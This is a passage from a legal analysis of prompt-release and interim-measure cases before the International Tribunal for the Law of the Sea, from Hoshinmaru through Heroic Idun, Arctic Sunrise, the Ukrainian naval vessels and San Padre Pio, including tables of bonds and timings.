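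In *Volga*, the Tribunal let Australia demand the full value of a ship accused of fishing illegally, and it did not answer Australia's argument that a bond should secure the maximum penalties. In *Hoshinmaru* it rejected that approach, at least for a licensed ship with false records. The closing phrase about the circumstances may apply to the maximum penalties as well as to confiscation, so a detaining State could still argue for the maximum in a more serious case.

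The judges did not explain how they arrived at 10 million. Russia's list comes to about 10.7 million without the ship, so they may have struck out the ship and rounded down. That would have left the maximum fines almost untouched, even though the judges had just said that maximum penalties were not a reasonable basis. They may also have started from Japan's 8 million and added something for the seriousness of the offence. Cogliati-Bantz writes that the Russian judge, Kolodkin, thought the bond too low and the Japanese judge, Yanai, thought it too high, although both had voted for it.

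### The formula that Japan had not rejected

Russia also claimed that Japan had accepted its method of calculation. At the December 2006 session of the Russian-Japanese fisheries commission, and again in talks in April 2007, Russian officials had presented criteria for setting bonds. These covered possible fines, compensation for damage, the value of the illegal catch and the value of the equipment used, including the ship. Japan had not objected, so Russia inferred that it had agreed. Japan denied that it had consented, even tacitly, and objected in particular to always including the ship's value.

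The Tribunal accepted that the minutes of such a commission can create binding obligations. In a 1994 case between Qatar and Bahrain, the International Court of Justice had treated the minutes of a meeting as binding because they listed commitments the two States had made. But the effect of minutes depends on their content, and the Russian-Japanese minutes recorded agreed views on some subjects and no agreement on bonds. Silence counts as consent only when a State could and should have spoken, and the judges found that Japan had no duty to respond.

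If silence had counted as consent, either State could have bound the other by handing it a document, and every delegation would have had to object to every document it received. The judges nevertheless encouraged States with long-standing fisheries relations to agree on a procedure for setting bonds, because doing so could build confidence and prevent disputes. They did not say whether they would follow an agreed formula that produced an unreasonable figure.

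### What Russia had consented to

Russia did not dispute the Tribunal's jurisdiction, which the judges based on Article 292 alone. The Soviet Union had also expressly accepted this jurisdiction when it signed the Convention in 1982, but it recognised ITLOS only for the prompt release of ships and crews. It chose arbitration for disputes in general and a special arbitral tribunal for fisheries, navigation, the marine environment and scientific research. It refused any compulsory procedure for disputes about sea boundaries, military activities or matters before the UN Security Council. ITLOS lists the Soviet choice of courts, and the treaty database of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) has the full declaration.

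When Russia ratified the Convention in 1997, it repeated these exclusions and added disputes about law enforcement in the exercise of its sovereign rights or jurisdiction. It did not mention prompt release. The United Nations' *Declarations and statements* lists no later Russian declaration.

Arresting a fishing boat in the EEZ is law enforcement of this kind, so Russia could have argued that the 1997 exclusion covered the *Hoshinmaru*. The argument would probably have failed, because an order for release does not decide whether the arrest was lawful. In effect, Russia had accepted that the Tribunal in Hamburg could order it to release a fishing boat, but not that a court could rule on the legality of the arrest.

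This suggests that a State may let a court decide a narrow question even when it refuses to submit the whole dispute. Losing on release costs the detaining State fairly little, since it still has a bond and its domestic case. (By analogy, a provider State might accept a quick ruling on whether a custodian hands over AI weights while refusing one on why it cut off access.)

The declarations are only modest evidence for this, however. Article 292 binds every State that joins the Convention, so the Soviet Union took on no extra obligation by recognising the Tribunal's power. A State with its own fishing fleet also has a reason to want the procedure, and Russia had used it against Australia in the *Volga* case. Belarus and Ukraine accepted the Tribunal in nearly the same words. They first did so as Soviet republics, which adds little evidence, but both repeated the acceptance when they ratified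 the Convention as independent States.

Russia's advance consent did not guarantee that it would always take part. It argued its case in 2007 and obeyed the ruling, but later refused to appear in the *Arctic Sunrise* and Ukrainian naval vessels cases, in which the applicants sought release under a different article.

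## Heroic Idun, 2022 to 2026: the ship was handed to a third State before a hearing

For fifteen years after the *Tomimaru* and *Hoshinmaru* judgments, no flag State asked the Tribunal for a prompt release. On 10 November 2022, the Marshall Islands asked for the release of the *Heroic Idun*, an oil tanker that Equatorial Guinea was holding. The next day the ship sailed for Nigeria under naval escort with its 26 crew, so the Tribunal could no longer order Equatorial Guinea to release it. The Marshall Islands then brought an ordinary case, which it largely won in May 2026.

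### A fine that did not free the ship

The facts come mainly from ITLOS's later judgment, *The M/T "Heroic Idun" (No. 2) Case (Marshall Islands/Equatorial Guinea)* (2026). On 7 August 2022 the tanker arrived at an oil terminal in Nigeria's EEZ but did not yet have clearance to load. The following evening, while it waited about ten nautical miles away, a Nigerian naval ship approached with its tracking signal switched off and told the tanker to follow. The master suspected pirates and fled. On 10 August Nigeria asked Equatorial Guinea, first over WhatsApp and then by diplomatic note, to arrest the tanker and hand it over.

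On 12 August an Equatoguinean naval vessel found the *Heroic Idun* drifting in the EEZ of São Tomé and Príncipe. Its officers said they had "orders to shoot" and escorted the tanker to Luba, in Equatorial Guinea. On 14 August the authorities moved 15 of the crew to a guarded building ashore and left the other 11 on board with armed guards.

On 23 September the defence ministry fined the master about €2 million for entering Equatorial Guinea's EEZ without permission and showing no flag there. The owners paid on 4 October. According to the Marshall Islands, officials had promised that the ship could leave once the fine was paid, but they continued to detain it.

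Nigeria repeated its request for the ship and crew on 12 September, and twice more before Equatorial Guinea's foreign ministry agreed on 27 October. On 5 November, officials of the two countries signed a document handing the ship and crew to Nigeria. The Marshall Islands had written to Equatorial Guinea six times between 16 August and 4 November, but Equatorial Guinea did not reply.

### Two days in November

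The Republic of the Marshall Islands' *Application for the Prompt Release of a Vessel and Her Crew* (2022) is dated 9 November and reached the Tribunal on the 10th. It warned that the transfer might happen "as early as today". The authorities had told the crew they would sail on 6 November, and a Nigerian naval vessel was waiting just outside territorial waters. An anchor problem and the chief engineer's hospital stay had apparently delayed the departure. At least six of the crew had caught malaria, and several had talked of suicide.

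Besides an order for release, the Marshall Islands wanted the Tribunal's President to immediately call on Equatorial Guinea not to hand the ship or crew to Nigeria. It cited the Tribunal's inherent powers and Article 90(4) of the Rules. That article lets the President call on both States to act so that an eventual order can still have effect, but only while a request for provisional measures is pending. The Marshall Islands had not yet requested provisional measures. It planned to start an arbitration within 48 hours and request them after that.

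On 11 November the President, Albert Hoffmann, issued an order that only scheduled the hearing, for the 24th. It did not require Equatorial Guinea to keep the ship where it was. The Marshall Islands repeated its plea in a letter the same day. According to ITLOS's *The M/T “Heroic Idun” Case (Marshall Islands v. Equatorial Guinea)* (2022), the Registrar forwarded the letter to Equatorial Guinea and replied that the Tribunal would deal with the application urgently. The tanker sailed that day with armed Nigerian guards aboard. On 14 November the Marshall Islands withdrew the application as moot, and the President removed the case from the list on the 15th.

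The Tribunal kept to its timetable. With a two-day hearing, its judgment would have been due by 9 December, four weeks after the ship left. The Marshall Islands, however, had waited 90 days to apply, though it was already protesting against any transfer to Nigeria on 26 August. It could have filed on 22 August, ten days after the seizure, and would then have had a ruling by about 21 September, five weeks before Equatorial Guinea agreed to the transfer.

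The delay is understandable. In August the owners heard that Equatorial Guinea had finished its investigation, and from late September they expected the payment to free the ship. The Marshall Islands also had reason to doubt that Article 292 applied.

### Did Article 292 cover this detention?

Equatorial Guinea had not accused the ship of illegal fishing or pollution, the offences for which the Convention expressly requires release on bond. The Marshall Islands therefore did not rely on those provisions, though it reserved the right to add them if Equatorial Guinea later explained why it had detained the ship.

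Instead it revived the argument that Article 292 also covers detentions the Convention forbids outright, a question the majority had left undecided in the *Saiga* case. It quoted a 1996 article in which Tullio Treves, later a judge of the Tribunal, took the same view. It also relied on the *Saiga* standard of proof, under which this reading of Article 292 needed only to be arguable.

The main obstacle is the text of Article 292, which enforces the Convention's provisions on release "upon the posting of a reasonable bond". A State with no right to hold a ship has no claim to a bond. The judges would also have to decide whether the arrest was lawful, which is normally a matter for the merits. The Marshall Islands thought the arrest was clearly unlawful because Equatorial Guinea had seized the ship in another country's EEZ. But Equatorial Guinea later defended the seizure as an operation against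 piracy, and the judges needed more than a hundred paragraphs to deal with that defence. They probably could not have done so fairly within a month.

The Marshall Islands also had to identify a bond in its application, and it proposed to treat the €2 million fine as security already posted. Equatorial Guinea could hardly have called the sum too low, because it had set the figure itself. But a State expects to keep a fine, whereas it may have to return a bond to the owner, so the Tribunal would have had to read "bond" more broadly than its usual meaning.

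As a fallback, the Marshall Islands argued that Equatorial Guinea had breached Article 292(4), which requires prompt release once the security is posted. The argument was weak because, as the Marshall Islands acknowledged, Article 292(4) concerns security set by the court.

No court has decided whether Article 292 covers a ship that was handed to a third State before a hearing. In the later case, the Marshall Islands again claimed a breach of the duty of prompt release, but it left the claim out of its final submissions.

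### The ordinary case

On 18 April 2023, while Nigeria still held the ship, the two States agreed to transfer the arbitration to a special chamber of the Tribunal, made up of three of its judges and one chosen by each side. On 27 April the owners reached a plea bargain with Nigeria's prosecutors. The owners pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, paid a fine and a further sum, and apologised in the shipping newspaper *Lloyd's List*. Nigeria dropped the charges against the crew and released them and the ship on 27 May, 288 days after the seizure.

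The chamber held its hearing from 6 to 14 October 2025 and gave judgment on 27 May 2026, exactly three years after the release. ITLOS's *Special Chamber Delivers Its Judgment* (2026) summarises the findings. The judges held unanimously that the seizure was unlawful. Piracy involves an attack on another ship or the people aboard it, and Nigeria's messages had described no such attack. Equatorial Guinea had made no inquiries in the roughly 60 hours between Nigeria's request and the seizure. The fine was also unlawful, because a coastal State may not punish a ship for entering its EEZ without permission.

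The chamber also held the transfer to Nigeria unlawful, because Equatorial Guinea had carried it out "without consideration of due process of law". A ministry had approved the transfer by diplomatic note. The judges voted 4 to 1 that the treatment of the crew, including their forced transfer, violated the Marshall Islands' rights. A flag State can cite the ruling the next time a government proposes to hand over a detained ship in this way.

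The Marshall Islands lost on the question of notice because the judges found no general duty to tell a flag State about enforcement measures against its ship. Article 73 contains such a duty for fisheries arrests, but it does not extend to every other kind of arrest. The Marshall Islands learned of the planned transfer on about 4 November, eight days after Equatorial Guinea had agreed to it. If it had been told on 27 October, it could have applied two weeks before the ship sailed instead of one day before. That would still have been too late for a judgment, but perhaps early enough for a hearing.

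### Why the handover did not "aggravate" the dispute

International courts have long held that States with a pending case must not aggravate or extend the dispute, or undermine the eventual decision. The Marshall Islands said Equatorial Guinea had breached this duty by sending the ship away after learning of the prompt release application. Equatorial Guinea answered that it had obligations to Nigeria, and that the duty, if it existed, was not "a trump card allowing one side to file proceedings and demand a standstill".

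The chamber accepted that the duty exists, citing a 1939 order of the Permanent Court of International Justice and a 2001 judgment of its successor, the International Court of Justice. But it held that the duty covers only actions related to the specific dispute before the court. The judges treated the prompt release application, which concerned whether Equatorial Guinea had to let the ship go, as a separate dispute from the case before them, which concerned whether the seizure and what followed were lawful. So they found that removing the ship during the first proceedings did not aggravate the second dispute. The judges were unanimous. They left open whether Equatorial Guinea had owed any duty to cooperate in the first case, which was "definitively closed".

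This reasoning fits the design of Article 292, which keeps release apart from the merits, but the result is troubling. By removing the ship, Equatorial Guinea brought about the end of the only case in which the duty might have applied. The court that heard the later case then held that the duty belonged to the earlier one. On this reading, a State that defeats a prompt release application by moving the ship may never have to answer for breaching the duty.

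The chamber could have treated release as one part of a single dispute without deciding the merits any earlier. Both cases involved the same States, ship and detention, and the applicant had announced the arbitration in the second paragraph of its application.

Equatorial Guinea's objection to a standstill has some merit, because a flag State could file a weak application just to block a transfer that the detaining State owed to someone else. But the block would last only about a month. Equatorial Guinea had already held the *Heroic Idun* for three months, and Nigerian officials had been questioning the crew there since 31 August.

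### What the damages replaced

The Marshall Islands first claimed almost US$55 million and the return of the fine. It raised the claim to US$58 million in its second written pleading, then cut it sharply at the end of the hearing:

| | First claim (2023) | Final claim (2025) | Award (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fine | €2.0 million | €2.0 million | €2.0 million |
| Lost hire, costs and repairs | US$39.8 million | US$11.0 million | US$7.9 million |
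| Harm to the crew | US$15.0 million | US$4.8 million | US$4.2 million |
| Further losses in Nigeria | included above | left to the judges | nothing |

The award comes to about US$14 million before interest. In *ITLOS Ruling* (2026), Gunn and Cyrson, who both worked on the case for the Marshall Islands, call it the Tribunal's largest ever. The award is about a quarter of what the Marshall Islands first claimed but more than three quarters of its final claim. Much of the difference between the two claims was for the time in Nigeria. The Marshall Islands largely dropped that part after Equatorial Guinea objected that the chamber could not judge a State that was not a party to the case.

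The first claim for the crew works out at US$2,000 a day for each of 26 people over 289 days, counting the first and last. The final claim uses the same rate but covers only the 92 days in Equatorial Guinea, and the award comes to US$1,750 a day for each person. At the awarded rate, the 197 days in Nigeria would have added about US$9 million for the crew alone.

Under the Tribunal's earlier case law, only an unconditional release breaks the causal link between an unlawful detention and later losses. The chamber held that a forced transfer under naval escort was not an unconditional release, and that the effects of Equatorial Guinea's wrongful act continued in Nigeria. But it awarded nothing for the months in Nigeria, because the Marshall Islands had not proved a sufficiently direct causal link and the events had taken place in a third State.

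The Marshall Islands had made this part of its claim hard to grant by specifying neither the losses nor an amount. Even so, the outcome is odd, because Equatorial Guinea owes nothing for the further detention into which it unlawfully delivered the ship and crew. If it had kept them for another 197 days itself, it would probably have owed much more. A State in the same position that cared only about damages would therefore do better to hand the ship over than to keep it.

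Money with interest fairly compensates the owners for most of what they lost, since a tanker's hire has a market price. It does much less for a sailor who spent over nine months in detention. An award nearly four years after the seizure also doesn't give the flag State the remedy Article 292 provides for, the ship's return while the legal argument continues.

### Could provisional measures have kept the ship in port?

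Nothing in Article 292 requires the detaining State to keep the ship within reach once an application is filed. Paragraph 3 lets that State release the ship at any time but is silent on giving it to someone else. In *Tomimaru* the judges warned States against using confiscation to defeat the procedure, but they did not mention transfers. After the handover, the Marshall Islands would have needed a new case against Nigeria, with the same doubt about whether Article 292 applied. (An escrow of AI weights would need a rule that the custodian keeps the copy intact until the ruling.)

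A request for provisional measures made in November could not have produced an order in time. The Marshall Islands first had to begin the arbitration. Article 290(5) then gives the two States two weeks to agree on a court before either can take the request to the Tribunal. Even if the Marshall Islands had begun the arbitration and requested measures on 9 November, it could not have gone to the Tribunal until the 23rd, and the ship left on the 11th. This route is slower than Article 292 for a ship about to sail.

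An earlier request might have worked. If the Marshall Islands had begun an arbitration and asked for provisional measures on 26 August, when it first protested against a transfer, it could have gone to the Tribunal on 9 September. The second *Saiga* case took 57 days from request to order. At that pace, the ruling would have come on 5 November, six days before the ship sailed. The Tribunal can also order a ship's release through provisional measures, as it did in 2019 for the *San Padre Pio*, a Swiss tanker that Nigeria had arrested. Offshore Energy's *ITLOS* reports that the arrest was for alleged illegal fuel trading, so the remedy extends beyond fishing and pollution cases.

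Article 90(4) is probably the more useful part of that route, because the President can act on it as soon as a request arrives. The Tribunal writes its own Rules and could add a similar power for prompt release cases. With that power, the President could have called on Equatorial Guinea on 10 November to keep the ship in port, without first deciding whether he had an inherent power to do so. Equatorial Guinea probably would not have complied, since it had ignored every letter from the Marshall Islands and had taken no step in the prompt release case.

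## Arctic Sunrise and the Ukrainian naval vessels: release ordered as an interim measure, against a State that stayed away

When a ship is held for something other than fishing or pollution, as the *Heroic Idun* was, its flag State can ask for provisional measures instead of prompt release. The Netherlands, Ukraine and Switzerland did so between 2013 and 2019, and in all three cases the Tribunal ordered the release of the ships and the people on board. Russia, the detaining State in the first two cases, refused to attend the hearings.

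### Interim orders before the arbitrators exist

Article 290(5) covers the months it can take to appoint arbitrators. A State that has begun the arbitration and asked the other State for provisional measures can go to the Tribunal if the two have not agreed on a court within two weeks. The Tribunal may order whatever it considers appropriate to preserve both sides' rights, and the arbitrators can change or cancel the order once they are appointed.

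Under the article, it must appear *prima facie*, or at first sight, that the arbitrators would have jurisdiction, and the situation must be urgent. The judges also ask whether the rights the applicant claims are plausible. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Kateka* quotes the Tribunal's definition of urgency, which requires a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm to those rights before the final decision.

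| | Prompt release (Article 292) | Provisional measures (Article 290(5)) |
|---|---|---|
| Detentions covered | Fisheries and some pollution cases | Any that raise a dispute the arbitrators could hear |
| What the flag State must show | A well-founded allegation that the detaining State has not released the ship on reasonable security | Apparent jurisdiction, plausible rights, urgency and a risk of irreparable harm |
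| Other proceedings needed | None | An arbitration against the detaining State |
| Wait before applying | 10 days from the detention | Two weeks from the request for measures |
| Security | Required | Only if the judges think it appropriate |
| Time limits | Hearing within 15 days, judgment within 14 days after it | Earliest possible hearing, no fixed limit for the order |
| Effect | Settles the question of release | Lasts until the arbitrators change it or decide the case |

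A flag State applying under Article 292 does not have to show that waiting would do lasting harm, because the Convention already entitles it to the ship in return for security. Release under Article 290 only protects some other right, such as freedom of navigation, until the arbitrators have ruled on it.

### The Arctic Sunrise: why the Netherlands chose this route

The *Arctic Sunrise* was a Greenpeace icebreaker registered in the Netherlands. According to ITLOS's *The “Arctic Sunrise” Case* (2013), Russian authorities boarded it in Russia's EEZ on 19 September 2013, detained the 30 people on board and towed the ship to Murmansk. Those on board had been protesting against Arctic oil drilling. A week later the Dutch government asked Russia whether a bond would help free the ship and how large it should be, but Russia did not answer.

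Russia had not accused the ship of illegal fishing or of causing pollution, so prompt release was not a realistic option. The Netherlands began an arbitration on 4 October and applied to the Tribunal on 21 October, after the required two-week wait. The judges heard the case in one day, on 6 November, and gave their order on 22 November, 32 days after the application. The present Rules allow about the same time for a prompt release case, so interim measures are not always as slow as they were in the second *Saiga* case. The flag State loses time before it applies, because it has to prepare an arbitration and then wait two weeks.

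Russia's only legal argument was that its 1997 declaration had excluded disputes about law enforcement from compulsory procedures. The Netherlands replied that Article 298 of the Convention lets a State exclude such disputes only if they concern fisheries or marine scientific research. The Tribunal agreed, at least prima facie, in a single paragraph. *Separate Opinion of Judge Jesus* (2013) reaches the same conclusion but says the Tribunal should have explained it properly, since it was the one point Russia had raised.

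On this reading, the two procedures partly complement each other. Russia's exclusion could well block an arbitration over the arrest of a fishing boat like the *Hoshinmaru*, and without an arbitration there can be no interim order under Article 290(5). But the boat's owner can still hope for prompt release, which Russia has accepted. A protest ship can't expect prompt release, but an interim order may be available because the exclusion doesn't block arbitration over its arrest.

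### How the Tribunal decided without Russia

Russia told the Tribunal on 22 October that it would not take part. On 5 November the judges refused a request by Greenpeace to file its own submissions. Russia wrote the next day to oppose the request, and said that its letter was not a form of participation.

The judges held that a case can continue in one side's absence if that side has had an opportunity to respond. They had sent Russia all the papers, put written questions to both States and offered to consider anything Russia submitted before the hearing closed. They also relied on the International Court of Justice, which has held that an absent State remains a party and is bound by the judgment.

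An absent State does not lose automatically, however. The judges said they had to protect the procedural rights of both sides and assess their claims on "the best available evidence". They asked the Netherlands for more documents and questioned its witness, a Greenpeace lawyer.

The Tribunal still never heard Russia's account of what happened on 18 and 19 September, before the arrest, as Anderson noted in *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Anderson*. Judge Jesus thought that some of those on board might have entered Russia's safety zone, but without Russia's evidence the judges could not tell which ones. Russia also gave up its chance to argue for a larger bond.

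### The order of 22 November 2013

By 19 votes to 2, the judges ordered Russia to release the ship and everyone on board, and let them leave the country, once the Netherlands posted a bank guarantee for €3.6 million. They did not explain the amount. The Netherlands had also asked them to order Russia to suspend its criminal proceedings, but they did not.

Under the guarantee for the *Arctic Sunrise*, the bank would pay only what the arbitrators awarded to Russia or what the two States agreed. A fine from a Russian court would not have triggered payment, whereas in the *Camouco* case the bank would pay after a final judgment by a French court or a settlement. The narrower guarantee makes sense if the dispute is about whether Russia could arrest the ship at all, but it gives the detaining State weaker security than a prompt release bond does.

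The judges set out the Dutch arguments that the ageing icebreaker needed constant maintenance, that it might leak fuel, and that the crew could never get back the days they spent in detention. They then found, in one sentence, that the situation was urgent, without saying which of these harms was irreparable. Kulyk (2013), one of the two dissenters, emphasised that interim measures exist to protect rights from irreparable harm.

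### Three warships and no bond

On 25 November 2018 the Russian coast guard arrested three Ukrainian naval vessels and their 24 servicemen near the Kerch Strait, which connects the Black Sea and the Sea of Azov. Ukraine began arbitration on 31 March 2019. Russia again stayed away from the Tribunal's hearing, but it reserved its right to take part in the arbitration, according to Mondaq's *International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea prescribes provisional measures*.

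Prompt release would have been a poor fit for Ukraine, even if the case had been about fishing. A bond secures the outcome of proceedings in the detaining State's courts, and Ukraine's argument was that warships are immune from those courts.

The harder issue was jurisdiction. A State may exclude disputes about military activities from compulsory procedures, and Russia had done so. In ITLOS's *Case Concerning the Detention of Three Ukrainian Naval Vessels* (2019), the judges therefore had to decide whether the arrest looked like a military operation or law enforcement. Each State's argument conflicted with its position elsewhere. Russia told the Tribunal in writing that the incident was military, but it was prosecuting the sailors for illegally crossing its border. Ukraine, which called the sailors prisoners of war, argued that the arrest was law enforcement. The judges thought law enforcement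 was the better description, partly because Russia was prosecuting the men under its ordinary criminal law.

The Tribunal ordered Russia to release the vessels and the servicemen immediately and without a bond. It had done the same in 2012 for the *ARA Libertad*, an Argentine warship that Ghana was holding. According to KHPG, a Ukrainian human rights group, the vote was 19 to 1, with only the Russian judge, Roman Kolodkin, against. But the American Society of International Law (ASIL 2019) reported that the judges did not think it necessary to suspend the criminal proceedings. Russia could therefore continue to prosecute the men after sending them home.

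### How the ships and crews got home

Russia eventually released all of these people and ships, but this does not mean that it complied with the orders, which required it to do so immediately and on the Tribunal's terms.

Most of the *Arctic Sunrise* crew were out of prison by the day of the order, on bail granted by Russian courts, according to a Reuters report by Hogan (2013). But they could not leave Russia. Wolfrum and Kelly, in *Joint Separate Opinion of Judge Wolfrum and Judge Kelly*, stressed that release meant the right to leave the country. The Netherlands posted the guarantee on 29 November, but Russia did not let the ship or the crew leave.

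The crew got out because of an amnesty that the Russian parliament passed on 18 December. It covered many other prisoners and happened to include hooliganism, the offence Russia had charged them with. The foreign members left in the last days of the month. Investigators lifted the ship's arrest in June 2014, and it sailed from Murmansk on 1 August, more than eight months after the order. In 2015 the arbitrators held that Russia had broken the Convention by failing to comply.

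The order may still have had some effect. It added to the pressure on Russia, which was about to host the Winter Olympics, and Russia may have preferred to free the crew without appearing to obey a court whose authority it rejected. Nobody outside the Russian government can easily tell whether the order mattered. The amnesty does not explain the ship's release, which came months later.

The Ukrainian sailors flew home on 7 September 2019, 105 days after the order, in an exchange of 35 people from each side. Russia returned the vessels 72 days later, on 18 November. ITLOS's *Case concerning the detention of three Ukrainian naval vessels* shows that Russia sent the Tribunal a report on 25 June and kept writing to it until November, so it was readier to deal with the Tribunal than in 2013. But the judges had ordered Russia to free the sailors unconditionally, and Ukraine had to give up prisoners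 to get them back. The negotiated exchange explains the sailors' release better than the order does, though the order probably helped Ukraine in the negotiations.

Ukraine's arbitration against Russia over the naval vessels was still under way in July 2026, more than seven years after Ukraine began the case. ITLOS's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) lists the appointment of one new arbitrator in February and another in July. If the vessels' release had depended on the final award, Russia could still have been holding them.

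### Prompt release by the back door?

Judge Jesus voted for the *Arctic Sunrise* order but objected to the bond, which he called "a back-door prompt release remedy". In his view, a State is normally entitled to investigate and prosecute suspects without outside interference, and early release can defeat a prosecution. The Convention makes an exception for fisheries and some pollution cases, where it generally allows only fines. In those cases, a large enough bond secures everything the detaining State could win, but it can't replace the presence of an accused person whom a court could send to prison.

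Jesus thought that the judges should have based the ship's release from Murmansk on the freedom of navigation and required no bond. On this view, judges should grant interim measures if the applicant has a good case for them, and a bond should not make up for a weak case. This is tidy, but it would require the judges to say more about the merits at an early stage. Jesus accepted this, and pointed out that they had already relied on the immunity of warships to free the *ARA Libertad*. But immunity is a fairly clear rule, and it is much harder to decide in a month, with one side absent, whether a coastal State may arrest protesters near an oil platform.

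His concern about prison arose in practice in the case of the *San Padre Pio*, the Swiss tanker that Nigeria had arrested in January 2018 over alleged illegal fuel trading. Nigeria had charged the master and three officers, all Ukrainian, who faced possible prison sentences. According to the CMLCMI Database, a collection of maritime rulings, the judges ordered Switzerland on 6 July 2019, by 17 votes to 4, to post a US$14 million bank guarantee. Switzerland also had to undertake that the four men would return for trial if the arbitrators found that Nigeria had not violated the Convention. In return, Nigeria had to release the ship, its cargo and the men.

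The undertaking was meant to solve the problem Jesus had raised by securing the men's return as well as money. Kateka doubted that it would work. The men were neither Swiss citizens nor residents of Switzerland, and Ukraine was not a party to the case, so Switzerland had no obvious way to send them back. He also complained that nobody could tell how the US$14 million was divided among the ship, the cargo and the crew. Neither side had asked for a bond, and the owner had chosen not to use Nigeria's own procedure for releasing the ship on one.

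*Separate Opinion Heidar* would have released only the ship and its cargo and kept the four men in Nigeria. That would have protected the prosecution better, but money cannot make up for the men's lost time as it mostly can for lost property.

A defender of these orders can answer that under Article 290 the flag State has to begin an arbitration and show that the matter is urgent and the harm irreparable. Article 292 requires none of this. *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Petrig* concludes that the *San Padre Pio* met the test. The majority pointed to a pirate attack on the ship while Nigeria was holding it, the danger of further attacks, and the long restrictions on the four men's freedom.

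Kateka applied the same test and reached the opposite result. The men were on bail and could live anywhere in Nigeria, armed guards had fought off the pirates, and an award could compensate the owner for the ship and cargo. He also expected the arbitrators to be in office within a few months. (In the *Arctic Sunrise* case the judges had said that this waiting period does not necessarily decide whether a matter is urgent.)

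These limits do restrain the Tribunal, but how much depends on how strictly the judges apply them. In *San Padre Pio*, the majority at least explained what harm it feared. The single sentence on urgency in the *Arctic Sunrise* order gives much more support to the back-door objection, because almost any detention takes days from the crew that they cannot get back. If that loss is always enough to show urgency, the test excludes very few detentions.

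The bond also did not lead to a quick release. The *San Padre Pio* left Nigeria only in 2021, the year the two States settled the dispute. ITLOS (2021) records their agreement that the interim order would lapse when the case ended.

### The Tribunal's speed in 2026

The Tribunal still decides requests for interim measures within weeks. On 5 June 2026 two mining companies, Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining, brought cases against the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-seabed mining beyond national jurisdiction. ITLOS's *President Heidar Reports to the Meeting of States Parties to the Convention* (2026) describes these as the first contentious cases before the Tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber. The companies could ask for interim measures under Article 290(1) without waiting two weeks, because the same chamber would decide the full cases.

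The chamber opened the hearings on 2 July and issued both orders on 18 July, 43 days after the companies applied. In the Nauru case, the judges unanimously ordered the International Seabed Authority to respect due process in its inquiry and in handling the extension of the company's exploration contract (Transnational Dispute Management, *Nauru Ocean Resources Inc v International Seabed Authority*, 2026). The Authority also had to give the company information about the procedures.

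In a more contentious case, against the United Kingdom, Argentina wanted to stop the Sea Lion oil project north of the Falkland Islands, which both States claim. According to MercoPress' *Argentina asks the law of the sea tribunal to halt Sea Lion* (2026), Argentina notified the United Kingdom of an arbitration on 28 September and applied to the Tribunal on 13 October. The judges heard the two States on 10 and 11 November and gave their order on 28 November, 46 days after the application.

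| Case | Arbitration begun | Interim order | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Arctic Sunrise* | 4 October 2013 | 22 November 2013 | 49 |
| Ukrainian naval vessels | 31 March 2019 | 25 May 2019 | 55 |
| *San Padre Pio* | 6 May 2019 | 6 July 2019 | 61 |
| Argentina v. United Kingdom | 28 September 2026 | 28 November 2026 | 61 |

Argentina lost by 18 votes to 3. MercoPress' *Law of the sea tribunal rejects Argentina's bid to halt Sea Lion* (2026) explains that the judges found the arbitrators would not have jurisdiction even prima facie. Argentina's main claims depended on who owns the islands, which the Convention does not regulate, and the general duty to settle disputes peacefully could not give the arbitrators jurisdiction on its own. The judges therefore did not consider whether the matter was urgent.

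Likewise, a flag State seeking a detained ship's release will lose, however urgent its request, if the underlying dispute appears to fall outside the arbitrators' jurisdiction. Under Article 292, the court's power does not depend on jurisdiction over any underlying dispute, so a detaining State can raise fewer objections before the judges reach the question of release.

Some States still bring an ordinary case over a detained ship. Luxembourg brought one against Mexico over the *Zheng He*, a dredger that Mexican authorities were holding in the port of Tampico. The case ended on 16 March 2026 without a judgment on the merits, because both States asked to discontinue it.

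Argentina still left Hamburg with assurances from Britain, which the judges recorded. Britain said that drilling would not start before 21 March 2027 or extraction before March 2028, and that it would grant no new licences while its licensing regime remained suspended. Eurasia Review's *The Sea Lion Order* cautions that these are promises and not an injunction. But they leave almost four months between the order and any drilling, in which the two States can appoint the arbitrators and Argentina can ask them for new measures.

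## What the cases have in common: why the rulings were fast, and when they were obeyed

Flag States have made ten applications under Article 292. Eight led to a judgment, and six of those judgments ordered a release. The Marshall Islands withdrew its application over the *Heroic Idun*, and Panama settled its case over the *Chaisiri Reefer 2* before a hearing.

| Ship (detaining State) | Filed | Days to judgment | Bond demanded | Security fixed by the Tribunal | Outcome | Days to release |
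|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Saiga* (Guinea) | 13 Nov 1997 | 21 | none | US$400,000 plus the cargo of gas oil | release ordered | 86 after judgment, 80 after the guarantee |
| *Camouco* (France) | 17 Jan 2000 | 21 | 20m francs | 8m francs | release ordered | |
| *Monte Confurco* (France) | 27 Nov 2000 | 21 | 56.4m francs | 18m francs, half of it the seized fish | release ordered | |
| *Grand Prince* (France) | 21 Mar 2001 | 30 | 11.4m francs | none | no jurisdiction | no order |
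| *Chaisiri Reefer 2* (Yemen) | 3 Jul 2001 | no judgment | a guarantee with no fixed sum | none | settled | 26 after the guarantee, 9 after filing |
| *Volga* (Australia) | 2 Dec 2002 | 21 | A$3.33m | A$1.92m | release ordered | |
| *Juno Trader* (Guinea-Bissau) | 18 Nov 2004 | 30 | none until the hearing, then €1,227,214 | €308,770 | release ordered | |
| *Hoshinmaru* (Russia) | 6 Jul 2007 | 31 | 25m roubles, then 22m | 10m roubles | release ordered | 10 after judgment, 1 after payment |
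| *Tomimaru* (Russia) | 6 Jul 2007 | 31 | 8.8m roubles | none | without object | no order |
| *Heroic Idun* (Equatorial Guinea) | 10 Nov 2022 | no judgment | none, but a fine of about €2m | none | withdrawn after the ship left for Nigeria | no order |

Four release dates are missing because a judgment cannot record what happened after it. A missing date doesn't show that the detaining State disobeyed, since the State has to release the ship only once somebody posts the security, and the owner may decide that the ship isn't worth that amount.

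### The Chaisiri Reefer 2: released nine days after the application

The *Chaisiri Reefer 2* was a refrigerated cargo ship under Panama's flag. According to ITLOS's *Application Filed on Behalf of Panama Against Yemen* (2001), the Yemeni coastguard arrested it for an alleged fisheries offence on 3 May 2001, as it left the port of Mukalla for Thailand with 765.74 tonnes of frozen fish.

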